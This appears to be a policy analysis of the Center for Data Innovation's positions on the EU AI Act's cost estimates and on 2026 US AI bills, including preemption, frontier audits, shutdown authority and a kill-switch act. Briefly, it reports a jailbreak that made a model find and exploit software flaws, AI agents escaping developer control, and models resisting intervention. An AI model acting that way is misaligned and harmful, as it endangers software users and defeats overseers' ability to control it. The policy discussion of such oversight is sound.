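CEPS's reply dealt only with the cost of meeting the requirements. The study also estimated the cost of certification, assuming that an outside body would examine every high-risk system at €16,800 to €23,000 each. Including certification brings the total back up to €4.4 billion, which is the fairest figure to compare with the Center's. The table adds up the study's annual figures for 2021 to 2025, using the higher investment forecast throughout. The last row applies Mueller's own estimate of how much of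 the economy the high-risk rules would cover.

| Systems covered | Allowance for existing practice | Certification | EU cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | No | €31.3 billion |
| All | Yes | No | €24.2 billion |
| 10 per cent | No | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10 per cent | Yes | No | €2.4 billion |
| 10 per cent | Yes | Yes | €4.4 billion |
| 35 per cent | Yes | Yes | €15.5 billion |

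CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for, but anyone can check the calculations. The study may well underestimate some costs. It left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and most of the experts at one of its workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Correcting for both could raise the total considerably, but the Center's estimate is seven times as high.

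The forecast for investment has the same weakness. If the Act reduced investment in high-risk systems by 20 per cent and those systems made up a tenth of the market, total AI investment would fall by about 2 per cent.

### The bill for a small firm

The €400,000 figure has a better basis. Renda and colleagues put the cost of setting up a new quality management system and getting one product through its assessment at between €193,000 and €330,050, plus €71,400 a year to stay compliant. The higher setup cost and one year of compliance add up to €401,450. CEPS objected that its original numbers were "actually different" and that the Center had probably just added them together. This was a little unfair, because the study itself gives that total as the top of its range for the first year.

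But that range is for a company with 100 employees, and the Center applied it to a small business, which has at most 50. For a firm of 50, the study estimates a cost of €216,000 to €319,000 if it has no quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it only needs to upgrade one. These figures rest largely on the experience of one expert on health software at Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought his estimates were the most realistic.

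The Center's claim about profits implies that a firm with a turnover of €10 million earns about €1 million. The study's highest figure for 50 employees would be 32 per cent of that firm's first-year profit, not 40 per cent. In later years, the €71,400 for maintenance would be about 7 per cent of profit, and a second product would cost much less than the first because the quality management system would already exist. The press release also referred to a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, but CEPS pointed out that only providers, the companies that put a system on the market, need a quality management system, so a shop that buys recruitment software would not have to build one.

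The Center overstated the problem for small developers, but the problem was real. A bill of €200,000 or €300,000 would matter to a company of 50 people. CEPS conceded that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs", and some businesses it interviewed said they might avoid regulated products altogether.

### Mueller's defence

The Commission had objected within days of the study's release that Mueller multiplied the compliance cost by all AI investment. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 per cent assumption was arbitrary. He said that the sectors with uses the Act classed as high-risk made up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy, and that regulators could add more later.

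Mueller was right that nobody knew what share of AI systems would be high-risk, and Renda and colleagues had already said so. But the Act does not treat whole sectors as high-risk. In education, as CEPS explained, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, so a timetabling program would not count. Mueller's defence also does not support his €31 billion total. If 35 per cent of systems were high-risk, the cost would be about €15.5 billion, even with certification included. The cost would reach €31 billion on the study's figures only if about 70 per cent of all AI systems were high-risk.

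He answered that if companies already did most of what the Act required, "surely that undermines the need for the law". The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. Both can be right, since a law may cost careful companies little and still be necessary for careless ones. But the dispute was about the Act's cost, which would be low in that case.

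Mueller also argued that requiring quality management systems would protect established companies, most of which have them, against new ones, which don't. He said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* that his figure included the cost of these systems, whereas Commission staff said that including it would be misleading because most AI companies already had them. The €400,000 figure includes this cost, but the €31 billion figure apparently doesn't, since the five requirements alone produce that total.

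In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, published that August, the academics Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission's cost analysis as well as the Center's. They noted that the Commission's official impact assessment was separate from the CEPS study, and that the Commission had deliberately left out some of the study's costs. The Center had treated the two documents as one, and so had attributed to the Commission figures that it had not adopted. Haataja and Bryson also called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist".

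The Center seems never to have answered CEPS directly. Barczentewicz and Mueller came closest in a December 2021 paper, in which they replied to "the Commission and a number of academics" but did not mention the rebuttal CEPS had published ten weeks earlier. They repeated both the €30 billion and the €400,000 figures, and argued that critics were counting only costs to existing businesses, when the greater loss would be the companies and products that were never created. That is a reasonable worry, but Mueller's July study had explicitly excluded such losses from the €31 billion estimate, so they cannot be used to defend that estimate.

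### What counts as AI

The December paper was more persuasive on its main subject, the Act's definition of AI. The draft Act covered software built with any technique on a list that included machine learning, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and statistical methods. Barczentewicz, a law lecturer at the University of Surrey, and Mueller asked what software is not ultimately based on logic.

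They imagined a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro applies a logical rule and helps to determine who gets a place, so under the draft it would be a high-risk AI system. A road-pricing scheme like the one London introduced in 2003 would also be high-risk. Some of their five examples are weaker. A bank's tool for finding a caller's case file, for instance, does not decide whether anyone gets a loan, and it is hard to see why it would be high-risk just because a bank uses it.

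The paper offered lawmakers two ways to narrow the definition. They could limit it to machine learning whose results humans cannot understand or trace, although Barczentewicz and Mueller admitted that this would penalise systems that are accurate but hard to explain. Or they could define AI by what a system can do, such as learn and adapt by itself. Both options reflected a wider argument, in line with ITIF's innovation principle, that the law should police unfair hiring whether or not the employer uses AI. The Commission answers that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a law against unfair hiring is of limited use to a rejected applicant who may be unable to show that the decision was unfair.

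Mueller said that he did not oppose all regulation. He saw "no urgent need to rush" and preferred what the Center calls algorithmic accountability, which holds the operators of AI systems responsible for the results. The Center also sent the Commission comments on the draft in August 2021, according to ITIF.

Lawmakers rejected most of this. They kept a single law for all sectors, with duties that apply before a product goes on sale, and added rules for general-purpose AI models that the Commission's draft had not contained. But they moved towards the Center's position on the definition of AI. The final Act has no list of techniques and defines an AI system largely by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. This does not show that the Center persuaded them, because the complaint was older than its paper. Of the 408 position papers that Renda and colleagues examined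 from the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, at least 37 had called the definition proposed at that time too broad.

### The delay of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments meant to make the Act simpler to implement. Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Fazlioglu explains in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It also gave relief to companies somewhat too large for the usual small-business exemptions, and reduced the overlap with product safety law.

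The postponement did not affect the years in Mueller's estimate, 2021 to 2025, because the Act as adopted in 2024 had already set August 2026 as the earliest date for the high-risk rules. Businesses therefore had no legal duty to pay for high-risk compliance in any of those years. This does not refute his estimate, because he and CEPS both assumed the rules would start earlier. The postponement does not show that he was right either, since a legislator who believed CEPS's figures could still have voted to give unprepared companies and regulators more time.

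The Center's numbers seem to have stayed in use after the dispute. In March 2026, while lawmakers were negotiating, the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE called for a postponement in *The Parliament Magazine*. The headline of Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, gave the same total that the Center had published almost five years earlier. The article also warned that compliance could take up to 40 per cent of a small firm's profits and reduce AI investment by 20 per cent. All three figures match the Center's, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, although Bonefeld-Dahl did not name it. She put the Act's actual cost at €3.3 billion a year, less than a third of what Mueller had forecast for 2025.

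This is the best evidence that the Center affected the debate, but it does not show that the Center affected the law. Lawmakers granted the delay Bonefeld-Dahl asked for, but she also relied on a German industry study, her own members' experience and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. No lawmaker or official is on record as having changed position because of the Center's work.

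The Omnibus left the Act's risk levels in place and added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, so it was not a general retreat from regulation. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU launched a team of 38 people to police AI companies four days after the Omnibus took effect.

### American costs and open models

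Two months later, ITIF was still asking for a simpler law, but now mainly on behalf of American companies. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF's Aegis Project, Nagrath (2026) argued that American firms would bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use. American chatbots account for more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones for 0.03 per cent. Chinese companies could therefore put money into research that their American rivals would have to spend on compliance.

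Her strongest point concerns fines, which can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue from all its businesses. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum would be almost $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected to earn from AI. But a company pays a fine only if it breaks the rules, and regulators need not impose the maximum. The formula also applies to European multinationals and to any Chinese company that sells AI in Europe. American firms face the largest costs because they have the most customers there, and those customers also make the market worth the expense.

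Nagrath's argument is in tension with the Center's earlier one. In 2021 Mueller warned that the Act would help foreign competitors take market share from European businesses. By 2026 ITIF was presenting the most successful foreign competitors as the law's main victims. Both claims can be true if American suppliers pass their costs on to European customers, and Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, business users and consumers would share the burden. But the more of their costs the suppliers pass on, the less those costs can weaken them against China.

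A week later, the Center took a more constructive line. Grady's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* advised the EU to concentrate on open models, which outsiders can download and adapt. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI, against roughly 75 per cent in the United States, and Grady cited an estimate that a world-leading closed model would cost Europe more than €800 billion over three years. Open models were only about four months behind closed ones. He blamed European regulation for part of the lack of scale, but praised the EU's existing open-source strategy and wanted more of it.

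He added that open models can make AI safer, since more researchers can inspect and test them. But a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, so any dangerous ability researchers find will already be available to everyone who has a copy.

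## Positions on American AI bills and executive action

In the United States, the Center deals with many separate bills instead of one large law, and it has a published test for judging them. In ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), the Center advised policymakers to determine whether a concern about AI is legitimate, whether it needs regulation now, and whether the rule has to be specific to AI. It recommended AI-specific regulation for four of the 28 concerns it reviewed, broader regulation that also covers AI for six, and measures short of regulation, such as research funding or technical standards, for 13. It recommended no new policy for the other five, including mass unemployment.

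The fear that a chatbot company will leak its users' conversations is legitimate, since a software bug in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It also justifies regulation, because the United States had nearly 1,800 data breaches in 2022. But the rule need not mention AI, because any company that stores personal data can lose it. The Center therefore proposed that Congress pass one national law on reporting breaches, which would override conflicting state laws, and require companies in general to publish their security policies.

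The Center did want the Justice Department to write guidelines on when police need a warrant to use AI for surveillance, because AI makes it much easier to follow people through public places. These guidelines would restrict the police, not the companies that build AI systems.

Applying the test to catastrophic risks, the Center recommended general regulation against AI that makes bioweapons easier to build, but only non-regulatory measures against superintelligence and new biological threats. Under these recommendations, Congress would not need a safety law specific to frontier models, the kind of law legislators have argued about most since then.

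### State laws and preemption

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using the threshold. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Omaar objected to SB 53 mainly because a state had passed it.

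Her remedy was preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, set a uniform rule that they may not change, or simply stop states from legislating on the subject.

In May 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, through a clause in a budget bill. Omaar supported them in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, writing that "the most powerful AI policy Congress could enact right now is restraint". State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI-related bills that year, and she expected conflicting rules to hold American companies back. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* argued for a revised version of the clause, saying that no single state should set the rules for the whole country.

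The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank close to the Democrats, warned against reading this as near-unanimous support for state AI laws. It blamed the defeat on how the sponsors had fitted the clause to the budget rules, and noted that Senator Ted Cruz had promised to bring the idea back.

A count of a thousand bills overstates the burden on companies, because most bills never become law. For frontier models, the laws that did pass have grown more alike. Maldonado explained in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) that New York had amended its law that March to adopt California's definition and that Illinois had matched it. The objection to differing state laws is stronger for rules on how businesses use AI to make decisions about people, where Colorado, Illinois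 and California have each written their own.

Opponents of preemption mostly doubt that Congress will replace the state laws it overrides. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state lawmaker complained that Congress had done almost nothing about the public's worries and was now planning to stop the states from acting. The Center for American Progress pointed to the Clean Air Act, which sets a national minimum and lets states adopt stronger protections. A similar law for AI would not satisfy Omaar, since a company selling nationwide would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

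The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Omaar supported it, so in 2025 the Center was willing to accept preemption without federal rules.

### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for national AI rules that would override burdensome state laws. This was close to what Omaar had wanted. Over the following months the Center took positions on more specific proposals.

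| Proposal | The Center's position | Main reason | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Welcomes the transparency and auditing provisions | National rules are better than state ones | A definition of frontier models that keeps up with the technology |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (July) | Supports it with changes | Copying threatens the American lead in AI | Narrower scope, stronger evidence, protection for research |
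| Government power to shut down models (August) | Wants a statute | Sudden orders make American AI look unreliable | Notice, appeals and limited remedies first |
| Fixed computing threshold for frontier models (August) | Opposes it | It will catch harmless models and miss risky ones | A definition based on dangerous capabilities |
| AI Kill Switch Act (September) | Advises against a mandate | It creates security risks and cannot reach every model | Better prevention, detection and containment |
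| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Opposes it | It would sacrifice benefits and help China | Safety research and testing alongside development |
| Joint safety standards (October) | Supports them | Cooperation on safety need not weaken competition | Antitrust law that allows both |

### Independent audits of frontier developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. The Center called the draft's transparency and independent auditing provisions a move in the right direction. This was a real change from its position in 2024, because the provisions would put binding duties on AI developers in order to prevent catastrophes.

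Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped devise the auditing system, described it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The government would license private verifiers to test the most powerful models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, would work with other agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. Verifiers would monitor each model continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If verifiers found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

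Hadfield argued that current state laws leave developers "grading their own homework". She was promoting her own invention, but the gap she described is real, because a company can faithfully follow its published safety framework even if the framework is poor. An article from Brookings, another Washington think tank, also called for compulsory outside audits, with serious criminal and civil penalties for companies that fail to comply.

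Hadfield admitted that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. She hoped a paid market for verification would attract the people and money to develop them. The lack of tests makes the timing of preemption important. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that under a federal plan from OpenAI, Congress could preempt state laws at once, while CAISI might need years to work out its evaluation methods. In the meantime, SB 53 would no longer apply and would have no working replacement. Any federal law that relies on unfinished tests has this problem, though Congress could avoid it by keeping state laws in force until the tests are ready.

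The dispute over state laws may also prevent any federal law from passing. An August article in Fortune (2026) called for a federal framework and warned Congress not to let preemption derail it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the draft had already divided the Democrats. Some were ready to compromise, while others wanted sweeping regulation.

Maldonado also objected to the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations, which the state laws share. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, and the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also now get similar abilities from much less training, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. She wanted Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous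 capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. Although the Center usually presents the EU AI Act as a warning, she cited it as an example of a more flexible law because the European Commission can change its threshold as technology improves.

She is right that computing power is a poor measure of danger. But California's strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, so 200 models do not mean 200 heavily regulated companies. A company can also estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what the model can do until it is tested. Khan also argued that an agency revising its own standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most expertise.

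### Who may switch off a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that would let Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June after private negotiations. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) complained that the government never published a standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied its concern.

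She would have Congress leave the power in place, but officials would first have to tell the company about the flaw in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair it. They would escalate only if the repair failed. The company would get written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal. Unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe, officials would try limiting access to a model before shutting it down worldwide. Mythos 5 came back for only about 100 vetted American institutions, which she took as proof that narrower measures had been available all along.

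Maldonado also wanted Congress to turn Trump's 2 June executive order on AI security into law and to create a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Making the order law would give developers more certainty but might add few obligations, since Khan described it as relying on voluntary checks before release.

One of her conditions would restrict the government considerably. Before limiting an American closed model, officials would have to show that open or foreign models did not already have the same capability. Withdrawing a tool achieves little if anyone can download a free replacement. But if open models are only about four months behind, as Grady wrote in September, the government would soon lose its power to act against most capabilities. A dangerous capability can also do more harm in a popular product than in an obscure model that takes skill to run.

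Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after incidents that month in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. The BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model. Companies would have to report serious incidents and keep the technical means to slow, suspend or stop their systems. Several AI safety groups supported the bill. Lieu argued that the government needs clear authority to stop a model that resists human intervention, and complained that it had "awkwardly" fallen back on an export law in Anthropic's case. He and Maldonado had drawn much the same lesson from that case.

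In *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026), David Kertai, the Center's research assistant, advised against mandating kill switches. He argued that hackers could attack the shutdown mechanism or send a false order, and that a developer may have no way to stop an open model running on someone else's computers. Officials would still have to work out which system was responsible, and shutting it down would not repair the computers it had already broken into. He added that cutting off an agent's network access or canceling its passwords is sometimes better than stopping the whole model.

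Kertai's best point is the security risk, which lawmakers would have to address in the design. His other points show that a kill switch is not enough, which its supporters can accept. The bill already provides for steps between a slowdown and a full shutdown, so it is less blunt than he implied. He also argued that companies can already build tools to stop their own services. If so, a duty to keep those tools should be a small burden, and it would bind a company that might otherwise neglect them.

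He also warned that government shutdown powers make foreign customers nervous about American AI. The Commerce Department did this without a kill-switch law, however, and Maldonado proposed a statute with clear rules in response. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, found that lawmakers had still not settled who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A similar bill from Senator John Kennedy failed in the Senate in September, and that month Newsom told his officials to consider a kill switch for frontier models in California.

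### A ban, a slowdown and common standards

In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Castro opposed it for the same reasons he opposes slowing AI in general, and ITIF wanted Congress to strengthen safety research, testing and security work instead.

Advocates of stopping superintelligence think that testing cannot do this. A test can show that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe, as an article in Fortune (2026) argued six months before the bill. Its author did not expect any amount of investment to change that soon. Castro's proposal for more testing does not address this argument. Hadfield also accepts that nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough, but she wants to develop the science of testing and give courts the power to block a release in the meantime.

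One problem with a ban is that officials would need extensive powers to enforce it. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill as a plan for "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". Thierer had reviewed Castro's privacy report in 2015.

Some AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown among themselves, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking both safety rules and an antitrust exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push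 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Castro's position, published on 2 October, was narrower, since he defended only joint work on common safety standards. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, noted that professional and standard-setting organisations already write advance standards for buildings, materials and electrical products. But common standards are hard to separate from a coordinated slowdown. If the leading companies agreed not to release a model until it passed a test, a hard test would slow them all down. Whether Castro's position would allow such a slowdown therefore depends largely on how strict he would let the standards be.

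### Which duties the Center accepts

After the midterm elections, Castro set out a wider programme in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). He described one possible coalition of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain AI companies, and another of pragmatists in both parties who want to speed up the use of AI. He recommended that the second group pursue more federal money for safety research, a national robotics strategy, and faster adoption of AI in health care, education and transport. Data centres would have to pay their fair share of electricity costs and meet environmental standards.

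He attributed pauses, data centre moratoriums and "expansive regulations covering everything from model safety to competition policy" to the first group. The actual bills do not divide so neatly. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, part of which the Center had praised, is also a bipartisan plan to regulate model safety. Neither coalition was close to passing much before the election. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September, but according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure they could plausibly pass by November was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

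The Center does not oppose all AI regulation. It has asked for binding laws on privacy, data breaches and fake sexual images, and for limits on police use of AI. It has also welcomed compulsory transparency and audits for frontier developers. It wants such rules to be national, narrow and based on evidence of a particular harm. The audits would restrain AI developers, but several of the other AI-specific rules it supports would mainly restrain someone else, such as the police, companies that copy American models, or officials who want to shut a model down.

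The Center does not always make overriding state laws a condition of its support for a federal law. Maldonado, for example, attached no such condition to her proposed shutdown statute. But where states already regulate companies, as they do on privacy and data breaches, the Center has asked Congress to override the state laws in the same law that creates the new federal duties. Its response to a bill that required independent audits but left SB 53 in force would show how much it wants audits without preemption.
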